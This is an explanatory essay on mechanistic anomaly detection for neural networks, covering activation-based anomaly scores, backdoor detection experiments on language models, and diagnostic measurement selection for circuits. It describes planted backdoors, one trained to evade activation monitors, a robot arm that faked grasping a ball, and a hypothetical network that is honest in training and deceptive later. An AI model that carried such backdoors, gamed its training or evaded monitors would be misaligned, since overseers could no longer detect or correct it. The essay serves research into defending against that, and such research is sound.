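There is no design specification for what a neural network's activations should be, but an investigator can learn what is normal from a trusted set of inputs. The investigator records the activations those inputs produce, then computes an anomaly score that measures how far the activations on a new input depart from that record. A high score means only that something unusual happened inside the network, and someone still has to find out what it was.

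The alternative is to collect examples of each kind of fault and train a classifier to recognize them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*. Their classifier averaged 97% accuracy on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety restrictions), 83% on hallucinations (invented facts) and 92% on backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). They report that it also detects new attacks, but training it requires labeled examples of abnormal behavior, which don't exist for a fault nobody has thought of.

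### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a network that predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted set, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the network again predicts a picture of the diamond, but because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look the same, so we can't tell them apart by checking the output. Christiano suggests finding the mechanism behind the prediction on the trusted set, then testing whether it also accounts for the new prediction.

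Something similar has happened in training. Neyman describes in *Heuristic Arguments* how OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Christiano states the problem using a number f(x), computed from the network's output, whose average over the trusted set is E[f]. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted set. Ordinary outlier detection checks whether x* itself looks unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag an ordinary input that the network handles in an unusual way, but not an unusual input that it handles in the usual way.

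He also sketches a decision rule for a simple case, in which the prediction can have several separate reasons, each accounting for a known share of the trusted set. Someone who prepared the set carefully may be confident that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for at most a small share ε. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete list of good ones. The rule flags a new input if at least one such group fails to explain it.

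Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005, and ε is 0.01. The first two reasons cover 0.995 of the cases, so the third might be bad, and the rule flags any input that only the third explains. The second reason must be good, because the other two cover only 0.605 of the cases.

This rule can raise false alarms. If a billion reasons are equally common and ε is one in a billion, any one of them might be the bad one, so the rule flags everything. Christiano considers that manageable and is more concerned about good behavior that is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, stopping a thief with a clever defense is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and a detector may flag it as readily as tampering. Using several sensors might help, because a safe diamond explains both a normal picture and a normal weight on a pressure plate, while a thief has to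 fake each of them.

All of this depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which Christiano said the center did not yet have. Since then, it has mostly worked on that problem. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which is about how to make heuristic mathematical reasoning precise, in the hope that this would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the more limited current goal of predicting properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as by running it on a sample of inputs.

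The center still has the original aim. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director describes plans to find mechanistic explanations of network behavior and use them to detect misalignment. In 2026, a commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* who had returned to the center wrote that the center had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there than it had in 2025.

### Four anomaly scores

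Experimenters have gone ahead without a definition of "explanation". Most of them treat the activations in a layer as the coordinates of a point and measure how far a new point lies from the trusted ones. This statistical method stands in for Christiano's idea by assuming that an unusual mechanism produces unusual activations.

Researchers usually compare scoring methods by their AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. If two anomalous inputs score 9 and 5, and three normal ones score 6, 3 and 1, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than anomalous ones. AUROC measures only the ranking, and turning a score into a probability takes further assumptions.

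The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x is from the trusted mean, taking into account how the trusted activations vary:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose two activations both have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the two activations rarely differ by so much on trusted inputs, even though each value is unremarkable by itself.

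The Mahalanobis distance can mislead if the trusted activations form more than one cluster. With one cluster around −5 and another around +5, a new point at 0 is exactly at the mean and has a distance of 0, although no trusted input came near it. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, avoids this by comparing the new point with its nearest trusted neighbors:

local outlier factor = (average density around the neighbors)/(density around the new point)

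The density around a point is roughly 1 divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbors. If a new point is 1 unit from a group whose members are also 1 unit apart, the factor is about 1, which is normal. If the members are only 0.1 units apart, the factor is about 10.

A program can calculate either score for each input as it arrives, using only the trusted set. David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose call this the online setting in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. In their offline setting, the program also has the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. They compare the online setting to high-stakes uses, where a detector has to catch bad behavior the first time it occurs, and the offline setting to uses where people can collect cases and improve the detector gradually.

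The likelihood ratio is an offline score. It fits one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions) to the trusted activations and another to the test batch, and compares how probable each makes the new point. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −D²/2 plus a constant, so the comparison reduces to two Mahalanobis distances:

log [P(x | test Gaussian)/P(x | trusted Gaussian)] = ½ [D(x from trusted)² − D(x from test)²] + constant

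A point scores high if it is far from the trusted inputs but typical of the test batch.

Quantum entropy also uses the test batch. Johnston and colleagues adapted this score from work on backdoors by Hayase and colleagues. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction. Any direction in which the test batch varies much more is suspicious. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance, which counts every direction equally, and the distance along the single direction with the most excess variance.

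Suppose a layer has 1,000 rescaled activations, and an anomaly shifts them by 6 units in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The anomaly adds only 36, so the AUROC is about 0.71. Along the affected direction alone, normal inputs are typically about 1 unit from the mean and anomalous ones about 6, which gives an AUROC of nearly 1. An online detector has no way to identify this direction in advance. But if half the test batch is anomalous, the batch's variance in that direction is about 10, compared with 1 for normal inputs, so the direction can be found from the batch.

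### Counting neurons outside their usual range

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) proposes a much simpler score. For each neuron, the method records the interval between a low and a high percentile of its activations on clean data. The score for a new input is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals. With limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles, a normal input should put about 2% of the neurons out of range, or 40 out of 2,000. The paper suggests flagging an input if, for instance, 10% are out of range.

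Scoring the activations takes little extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. On 12 sets of tabular data, the average AUROC was at least 0.79 for each of three network sizes, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method. With an image network trained on ordinary photographs, the score separated pictures of space from familiar images with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the settings, compared with 0.68 for the best competing method. With a network trained on city sounds, it detected gunshots with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.80.

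The count doesn't reflect unusual combinations of activations. In the example with two correlated activations, the point (2, −2) scores 0 if the activations follow a bell curve, because both values are inside the limits of about ±2.3.

It is also doubtful that the count detects unusual mechanisms at all. Hinkamp and colleagues found that it beat almost all competing methods on tabular data even with an untrained network. An untrained network has learned no mechanisms, so in that case the count can only measure how unusual the input is. That is useful for rejecting corrupted data, but it is ordinary outlier detection, which Christiano distinguished from his proposal. Hinkamp and colleagues did not test the count on language models.

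### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues built their test so that the network would handle similar inputs in two different ways. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and the meaning of sentences. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to follow a rule that can give wrong answers when it contained a name like Bob. In the original arithmetic version, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The researchers trained the detectors only on Alice examples, then tested whether they could flag the Bob ones.

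Earlier versions of the test used two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. The trusted set has four Alice-like names, and the test set has the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names. The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each task and the test questions from the hardest quarter, to imitate a supervisor who can check only easy work. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

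The table gives the AUROC for quantum entropy (the best offline score) and the local outlier factor (an online score). Both combine scores from different layers.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
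| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | – | – | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Quantum entropy averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. The Mahalanobis distance, used online, averaged 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Access to the whole batch did not always give a better result. For Mistral, the likelihood ratio averaged 0.828 with that access, while the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 without it. No detector worked for both models on all tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

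Llama's average is poor partly because it includes tasks on which the model never learned to treat Bob differently. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such tasks because there is nothing to detect, but the published averages match the results for individual tasks only if some of them are included. Excluding them gives averages of 0.93 for Mistral (without modular addition) and 0.86 for Llama (without science questions and hemispheres), which removes more than half of the gap between the models.

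Another problem with the science questions was that over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the normal test questions also differed sharply from the trusted set. The city population task had a similar imbalance, but quantum entropy still separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly on it in Mistral.

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, just as two faults in the circuit can cancel at G. Johnston and colleagues therefore calculated the AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and those on which they disagree. For Mistral with quantum entropy, it was 0.926 when they agree and 0.964 when they disagree. For Llama, it was 0.806 when they agree and 0.766 when they disagree. So the detectors can often flag an unusual process even when its output is correct, which is the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection.

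It is less clear that they were always detecting the process. Mistral barely changed its behavior for Bob on modular addition, yet quantum entropy reached 1.00 on that task. It may have been detecting the difference in names, whether or not that changed the model's answers. On sentiment, the models clearly learned Bob's rule, but the Mahalanobis distance detected it poorly.

### Which layer to look at

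The scores vary between layers, and combining layers often helps. On sentiment in Mistral, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.75 in individual layers and 0.98 with the layers combined. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the average AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

The best layer depends on the model and the task. For the Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues list layer 25 as the best in Mistral and layer 10 in Llama, although both models have 32 layers. In Mistral, using layer 25 instead of an average layer raises the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.73 on the sentence task but lowers it from 0.81 to 0.80 on hemispheres. An investigator can't identify the best layer from the trusted set alone, because comparing AUROCs requires known anomalies.

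The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor tend to do well on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their AUROCs. Both do well only where Alice and Bob activations are far apart relative to their spread. Running several detectors that differ only in their scoring formula therefore adds little independent evidence.

Johnston and colleagues got a more independent signal from attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal quantity affects the output. Applying the local outlier factor to these estimates raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.96 on the sentence task in Mistral. But on average the estimates worked no better than plain activations, and simply combining the two didn't help. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier account of the project, likewise found that no mechanistic method consistently beat activation-only baselines.

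### Perturbing the weights

Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani take a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They do not look at activations. Instead, they ask how far the trusted examples can account for the network's output on a new input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should affect both of them. The method works as follows:

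1. Record the network's own prediction for each trusted example and for the new input.
2. Change the network's weights slightly, many times over. Each step combines random noise, a correction that keeps performance on normal data good, and a pull back toward the original weights.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every input, which is how far the altered network has moved away from supporting the original prediction.
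4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 after four changes. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, which suggests that the two share a mechanism. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

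Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why this should detect backdoors. A hidden backdoor must not spoil the network's normal performance, so it should depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect normal inputs. They checked this on a small image network with about 12,500 weights, ranking the directions in which the weights can change by how strongly each affects the trusted loss. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean inputs, but it took 1,605 to reach the same share for inputs with the backdoor trigger. They caution that larger networks may behave differently.

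### Results on planted backdoors

For image networks, they used a rating that rewards a defense for stopping attacks and penalizes it for disrupting normal use:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1)/2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A detector that reduces attack success by 90 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The best online version of the method also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of seven attacks and four sets of images, and an offline version scored 0.97. The next best defense, STRIP, scored 0.83. It blends other images into the input and checks how uncertain the prediction becomes.

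These figures are for networks in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training data. When the attacker altered only 0.1%, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59, so neither was much better than doing nothing. The ratings for detectors are somewhat optimistic, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized each one's rating. A real defender couldn't do that without knowing which inputs were attacks.

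They then trained backdoors into language models, so that the models gave a hostile reply when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, while the contextual trigger was a biography that the model had to recognize, from its description, as a software engineer's. For the disguised backdoor, the training also penalized activations that looked unusual. The table gives the AUROC for each.

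| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Perturbing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In general, someone who controls a network's training can defeat activation-based scores by training the network to make abnormal processing look normal. Perturbing the weights still worked in this experiment, but the attacker had trained the model to evade the Mahalanobis distance, not this new method.

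The main drawback is that the method is slow. Each input took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation score to pick out suspicious inputs and their own method to check them. The method also needs a fairly clean trusted set. In one image experiment, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99, but when 5% of a larger trusted set contained the same trigger as the attacks, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

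### What planted backdoors leave untested

Backdoors are convenient for experiments because the researcher knows exactly which inputs should trigger the abnormal mechanism. Christiano recommended them as a first test for that reason, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wants to draw. A backdoor is added to a network that already works, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues' explanation of their results depends on the backdoor being largely separate from normal processing.

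Other kinds of bad behavior may be less separate from normal behavior. Christiano's example is a network that gives honest predictions during training because they serve some other goal, and later gives false ones for the same goal. He notes that both behaviors would involve the same parts of the network, but hopes a detector could still distinguish the mechanisms behind them. High scores on planted triggers are only weak evidence that a detector could do this.

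Quirky models are closer, because Alice and Bob answer the same questions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the offline version of their method on a quirky addition model and got an AUROC of 1.00. But their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and quantum entropy had already reached 1.00 on addition with harder questions. A more informative comparison would use tasks where the activation scores did badly even though the model had learned Bob's rule, such as sentiment in Llama.

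## How much is lost by looking one step ahead

GDE scores each measurement by the entropy it would leave on average, without considering the measurements that come after it. A full plan would specify what to measure first, what to measure next after each possible result, and so on until one candidate remains. The best plan takes the fewest measurements on average, and looking one step ahead sometimes fails to find it. A program may need even more measurements if it considers only a sample of the candidates or can only approximate their probabilities.

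### Why programs don't compute the best plan

A plan for n yes-or-no measurements starts with one of n choices, then specifies a plan for the other n − 1 after each of the two results. The number of possible plans is therefore n times the square of the number for n − 1 measurements. There are 12 possible plans for three measurements, 576 for four, and more than 16 trillion for six.

A program doesn't have to compare them all. Heckerman and colleagues point to dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and solves each situation only once, whatever order of measurements led to it. But each measurement may be unread, "yes" or "no", so n measurements give up to 3ⁿ situations. That is about 3.5 billion for 20 measurements, and more than 10⁷⁶ for a circuit with 160 wires to read. Like finding the best repair plan, finding the cheapest sequence of measurements is NP-hard, as Rodler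 and Schmid note, so probably no method is fast on every device.

### When one step is enough

Pattipati and Alexandridis showed in 1990 that one-step lookahead gives the lowest possible average number of tests under certain conditions. Feldman and colleagues, who cite the result, give equal test costs and equal failure probabilities as examples. The chain of four inverters meets both if the output is wrong and a single fault is equally likely to be in A, B, C or D. Starting in the middle takes two readings, which is the lowest possible average for telling four equally likely suspects apart with yes-or-no answers.

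Now suppose that A and D, at the two ends, each have a probability of 0.45, and B and C have 0.05 each.

| First reading | Expected entropy left | Average readings until one suspect remains |
|---|---|---|
| c, in the middle | 0.325 | 2.00 |
| b, next to A | 0.330 | 1.65 |

The entropy rule chooses to read c first because that splits the probability exactly in half. This always leaves two suspects, which take a second reading to separate. Reading b first identifies A as the fault in 45% of cases. If A is working, reading d identifies D in another 45%, and a third reading is needed only to separate B from C. The two starting points differ by 0.005 in expected entropy, but starting at c takes 21% more readings on average.

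This loss matters only to a technician who insists on certainty. After the reading at c, the leading suspect has a probability of 0.9, so a technician who stops there needs one reading and is wrong one time in ten.

Even when all tests cost the same and all faults are equally likely, looking one step ahead can fall short of the best strategy, depending on which tests are available. Suppose there are eight equally likely faults, numbered 1 to 8. A technician can check any one of them separately, and also has three group tests, which show whether the fault is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, in {1, 2, 3} or in {4, 5}. The entropy rule starts with {1, 2, 3, 4}, the only even split. No test then divides the remaining four faults in half, so finding the fault takes 3.25 tests on average. Starting with {1, 2, 3}, and then testing {4, 5} if the fault isn't in the first group, takes 3.125 on average, so the entropy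 rule needs only 4% more tests.

Some related problems have a simple optimal testing order even when costs and probabilities differ. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (2025) describes one for a system that works as long as at least k of its n parts work. The aim is to find out whether the system works, without identifying every faulty part. Let c be the cost of testing a part and p the probability that it works. Testing parts in increasing order of c/p gives the cheapest proof when the system works, and testing them in increasing order of c/(1 − p) gives the cheapest proof when it doesn't.

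The technician can choose a safe first test without knowing in advance which order to use. Proving that the system works requires k working parts, and so at least the first k tests in the c/p order. Proving that it has failed requires n − k + 1 faulty parts, and so at least the first n − k + 1 tests in the other order. The two lists have n + 1 entries in total, but there are only n parts, so at least one part is on both lists and can be tested first. GDE can't use this shortcut because it has to find out which components are faulty.

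### A limit on the loss

There is a limit to how badly one-step lookahead can do, at least when the results are free of noise. Zheng, Rish and Beygelzimer (2005, posted online in 2012), in *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation*, derive it from earlier results by Dasgupta and by Kosaraju and colleagues. It applies under these conditions:

- Every candidate predicts a definite result for every test.
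- Each test has two possible results, and all tests cost the same.
- The tests together can tell all the candidates apart.

The most informative test is then the one that splits the probability most evenly. Choosing such tests one at a time takes at most about log(1/p) times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. This factor is large if some candidate is extremely unlikely, but adjusting the probabilities slightly makes it grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The limit still holds if the program finds only an approximately even split.

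With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the best conceivable plan needs about 10 tests. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee multiplies this by the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9, so it allows the rule about 69 tests. That is far fewer than checking the candidates one by one, which takes about 500 on average, but it doesn't show that the rule is close to optimal. The guarantee is even weaker when any combination of components may be faulty, because each extra component doubles the number of combinations.

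### When results are noisy

GDE doesn't fully meet the first condition, because an uncommitted candidate predicts no value. Noisy instruments don't meet it either, and with noise the one-step rule can fall far short of the guarantee.

Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in A or B. A meter would show which, but there is a 0.5 probability that it is connected backwards. Reading the meter on the device gives no information about the fault, because a high reading is equally likely whether the fault is in A or B. Checking the meter against a known voltage gives no information about the fault either. Doing both identifies the fault.

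The technician also has a crude test that gives the right answer 60% of the time, with independent errors. One crude test lowers the expected entropy by only 0.02, but that is more than 0, so the one-step rule chooses it every time. To reach a probability of 0.95, the technician has to repeat the test until one answer leads the other by eight, which takes 37 tests on average. The conclusion is still wrong about 4% of the time. Looking two steps ahead would find the plan that needs only two measurements.

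Adding the meter's wiring to the list of things to diagnose solves this particular problem. There are then four equally likely cases, and checking the meter eliminates half of them, so the entropy rule no longer rates that check as useless. But the program may also take measurements to resolve unknowns unrelated to the fault.

### When even the next test is hard to score

A program can list all the candidates for the circuit in the earlier examples, but this is often impossible for the computer networks that Zheng and colleagues studied. A test sends a message along a path of machines and, without noise, fails if any of them is faulty. When there is noise, a faulty machine sometimes lets the message through.

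They show that the expected entropy after a test is:

constant + Σ P(t) log P(t) − Σ P(t, s) log P(t | s)

Here t is the result of the test, s is the combination of working and faulty machines on its path, and all probabilities are conditional on earlier results. The formula has the same structure as GDE's, except that its last term replaces p(U) log m.

The probabilities in this formula are hard to calculate exactly because test results link the states of different machines. Suppose two machines each have a 0.1 probability of being faulty, and a noise-free test that covers both fails. Each machine now has a 0.53 probability of being faulty. Multiplying the two machines' probabilities would give a 0.28 chance that both are faulty, but the true chance is 0.05, because one fault is enough to explain the result. With many overlapping paths, the program may have to consider a huge number of combinations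 of machine states.

Zheng and colleagues use belief propagation, a standard way of approximating such probabilities:

1. For each machine and each test on its path, calculate how probable the machine's states are, given the evidence from the rest of the network.
2. Pass these numbers between neighboring machines and tests, and update them until they settle.
3. Use the same numbers to estimate the entropy terms for every remaining test.
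4. Carry out the test with the lowest expected entropy, then start again from the numbers already calculated.

The method is exact if the network of machines and tests has no loops. Otherwise it is approximate and may never converge. Its main advantage is that a single run scores all the remaining tests.

The researchers compared this method with exact calculation on simulated, Internet-like networks of 485 machines. They varied the noise level and varied the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.3. The average error in each entropy term was at most 2%, except in one setting where it reached 10%. Despite these errors, the two methods removed almost the same amount of uncertainty with almost the same number of tests.

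In one exception, the entropy stopped falling early and the program stopped after only a few tests. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to their stopping rule, which ended a session if the last five tests had removed almost no entropy. Such a rule is risky because, as in the meter example, a test that reveals nothing by itself may make the next one decisive.

Approximating the probabilities barely worsened the results on these networks. But both methods looked only one step ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how close either came to the best plan.

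### Experiments on circuits

De Kleer, Raiman and Shirley made the most direct comparison with optimal plans in 1992, when they tested one-step lookahead on ISCAS-85, a standard set of digital circuits. Siddiqi and Huang report that one-step lookahead used close to the optimal number of measurements for single faults. This is good evidence for the one-step rule, but it doesn't cover multiple faults, where there are far more candidates.

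GDE's main difficulty with multiple faults is computing time. Siddiqi and Huang ran a teaching version of it on small pieces of the ISCAS-85 circuits. With single faults, it took 2 seconds on average for 13 gates and 48 minutes for 17.

Their own program avoids listing candidates. It converts the circuit into a logical form and uses it to calculate the exact probability of each component's failure and of each wire's value, in time proportional to the size of that form. It then measures the most uncertain wire of the most suspect component. On the small circuits it took a hundredth of a second. Averaged over the five sizes, it needed 3.8 measurements for single faults, against GDE's 3.5, and 3.3 for triple faults, against GDE's 3.8. So on circuits small enough to compare, scoring components and wires instead of whole candidates required few extra measurements.

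The next table gives the average number of measurements for single faults on larger circuits. Every gate had a failure probability of 0.1. The last column is for a version that treats each group of gates as one component.

| Circuit | Gates | Random order | Most uncertain wire | Most suspect component first | Same, with gates grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 6.7 | 15.4 |
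| c499 | 202 | 109.6 | 58.1 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| c880 | 383 | 221.0 | 26.8 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| c1355 | 546 | 327.2 | 82.6 | 34.1 | 9.3 |

With five faults, starting with the most suspect component took between 7.2 and 19.3 measurements, while measuring the most uncertain wire took between 68 and 204.

The program used exact probabilities for all the middle columns, so the large differences between them come from the rule for choosing a measurement, not from sampling or approximation. On c1355, starting with the most suspect component took 34.1 measurements on average, while the grouped version found the same faults in 9.3. The best plan can't need more than about 9.3, so at least about 25 of the 34 measurements were avoidable. A one-step rule can therefore be far from optimal if its score is poor. This rule doesn't calculate the expected entropy of the candidates, so we can't infer from its result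 how GDE would do on c1355, which was too large for GDE.

The grouped version combines gates whose signals all reach the outputs through a single gate. It looks inside a group only after finding the group faulty. This makes larger circuits manageable, but the program usually has to know all the inputs of a faulty group before it can finish diagnosing that group. On c432, where some groups have many inputs, grouping more than doubled the number of measurements. Breaking up every group with more than four inputs brought the average down to 8.8.

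For still larger circuits, Siddiqi and Huang copy gates that feed several groups, so that each group has its own copy. The copied circuit allows some impossible candidates, in which one copy of a gate is faulty and another works. The program removes these by giving all copies of a gate the same state once the state of one is determined. With this addition, it solved 157 of 300 cases on c7552 (3,512 gates), including some with five faults. It could not handle c6288, which has hardly any groups.

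### Choosing from a sample of candidates

The more common way to handle a large device is to score measurements using only a few candidate diagnoses. *Efficient Sequential Model-Based Fault-Localization with Partial Diagnoses* (2016) gives the example of the circuit c432, which can have 6,944 diagnoses. De Kleer's *Focusing on Probable Diagnoses* (1991) made diagnosis practical for devices of about 3,000 components by concentrating on the probable diagnoses. Siddiqi and Huang cite later work by de Kleer showing that this focus generally increases the average number of measurements.

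Pollsters avoid this kind of sample, because the most probable candidates may not be representative of the rest. Rodler (2022), in *Random vs. Best-First*, tested whether random samples would be better. He gives an example with four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Result of measurement 1 | Result of measurement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.37 | yes | yes |
| D2 | 0.175 | no | yes |
| D3 | 0.175 | yes | yes |
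| D4 | 0.28 | no | no |

Measurement 1 splits the probability 0.545 to 0.455, and measurement 2 splits it 0.72 to 0.28, so measurement 1 is better. But if the sample leaves out D1, measurement 1 appears to split the probability 0.28 to 0.72 and measurement 2 almost evenly, so the entropy rule picks measurement 2. A sample of the three most probable candidates must include D1, so it couldn't produce this mistake, although it could make the two measurements look equally good.

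Rodler ran his experiments on eight faulty ontologies with between 7 and 1,782 minimal candidates. He drew samples of 2, 6, 10, 20 and 50 candidates, and compared samples of the most probable, the least probable and random candidates, and faster approximations of each. For every combination, he ran ten sessions with each of four rules for choosing a measurement. Each session ended when one minimal candidate remained.

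Random samples gave the best estimates of how many candidates a result would eliminate. The most probable candidates gave the best estimates of how likely each result was, because a few of them often held most of the total probability. With 50 candidates, the median correlation between estimated and true likelihoods was 0.99 for the best kind of sample and 0.86 for the worst.

Samples of the most probable candidates needed the fewest measurements more often than any other kind of sample, both overall and with the entropy rule. Rodler picked the true diagnosis at random from all the minimal candidates. If each was equally likely to be picked, the prior probabilities carried no information about the true fault, which makes this result more impressive.

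The exceptions depended on the rule. RIO did best with random samples. A rule that tries to isolate a single probable candidate did worst when the sample held the most probable candidates. On the University ontology, with samples of 50, this rule took 58 measurements with the most probable candidates and 25 with random ones. Even 25 is far more than the seven or so that repeated halving would take to tell 90 candidates apart. The choice of rule probably added more measurements here than the choice of sample.

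Larger samples improved the estimates but didn't reliably reduce the number of measurements, and sometimes increased it. Rodler suggests that one-step lookahead is the reason. If the score only approximates the value of a measurement, calculating the score more accurately may not help much. For the same reason, a program can find a measurement with an almost perfect score without finding a good plan.

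Rodler's rankings show how often each kind of sample won, but not by how much. He also had to use ontologies small enough for a program to find every minimal candidate, whereas sampling matters most on systems where that is impossible.

The right sample size also depends on how long a measurement takes. Rodler found that, for a given sample size below ten, sampling the most probable candidates usually gave the shortest total time, whether a measurement took one minute or ten. De Kleer and Raiman's *Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis* (1995) describes a program that chooses during the diagnosis whether to compute more or take another measurement. The user supplies the relative cost of each, and the program estimates the benefits from simple models based on past experience. When measurements are expensive, it behaves exactly like GDE and Sherlock. When computation is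 expensive, it accepts less carefully chosen measurements and completes the diagnosis at a much lower total cost.

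## When an anomaly score can be read as a probability

GDE's posterior probabilities rank the possible causes of a known fault, whereas a network's anomaly scores rank inputs. After the readings F = 10 and G = 12, the technician knows that the circuit is faulty. Exactly one candidate diagnosis is correct, so the probabilities add up to 1, and evidence against [M1] makes [A1] more probable. Ten inputs can all have high anomaly scores or all have low ones, and a high score doesn't identify a cause or even establish that anything went wrong.

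De Kleer and Williams write that people troubleshooting a device presume the model is correct, so they take a mismatch between the two as a sign of a broken part. People forming a scientific theory instead presume that the thing under study is correct and take a mismatch as a sign of a mistake in the model. Someone who sees a high anomaly score can't presume either, because the network may have processed the input abnormally or the trusted set may have lacked a normal kind of input.

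### What a distance leaves out

The probability that a network has malfunctioned, given its activations a, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(fault | a) = P(a | fault) × P(fault) / [P(a | fault) × P(fault) + P(a | normal) × P(normal)]

A Gaussian fitted to the trusted set gives only P(a | normal). The formula also requires P(a | fault), which is the distribution of activations during a malfunction, and the base rate P(fault), which is the share of inputs that cause a malfunction.

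Suppose an activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on trusted inputs, and it reads 3 on a new input. The base rate is 1 in 1,000. The probability of a fault then depends on what faults do to this activation:

| Effect of a fault on the activation | Density at 3 if normal | Density at 3 if faulty | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.10% |
| Spreads it evenly from −50 to 50 | 0.0044 | 0.010 | 0.23% |
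| Shifts its mean to 3 | 0.0044 | 0.40 | 8.3% |

The distance from the trusted mean is 3 in every row.

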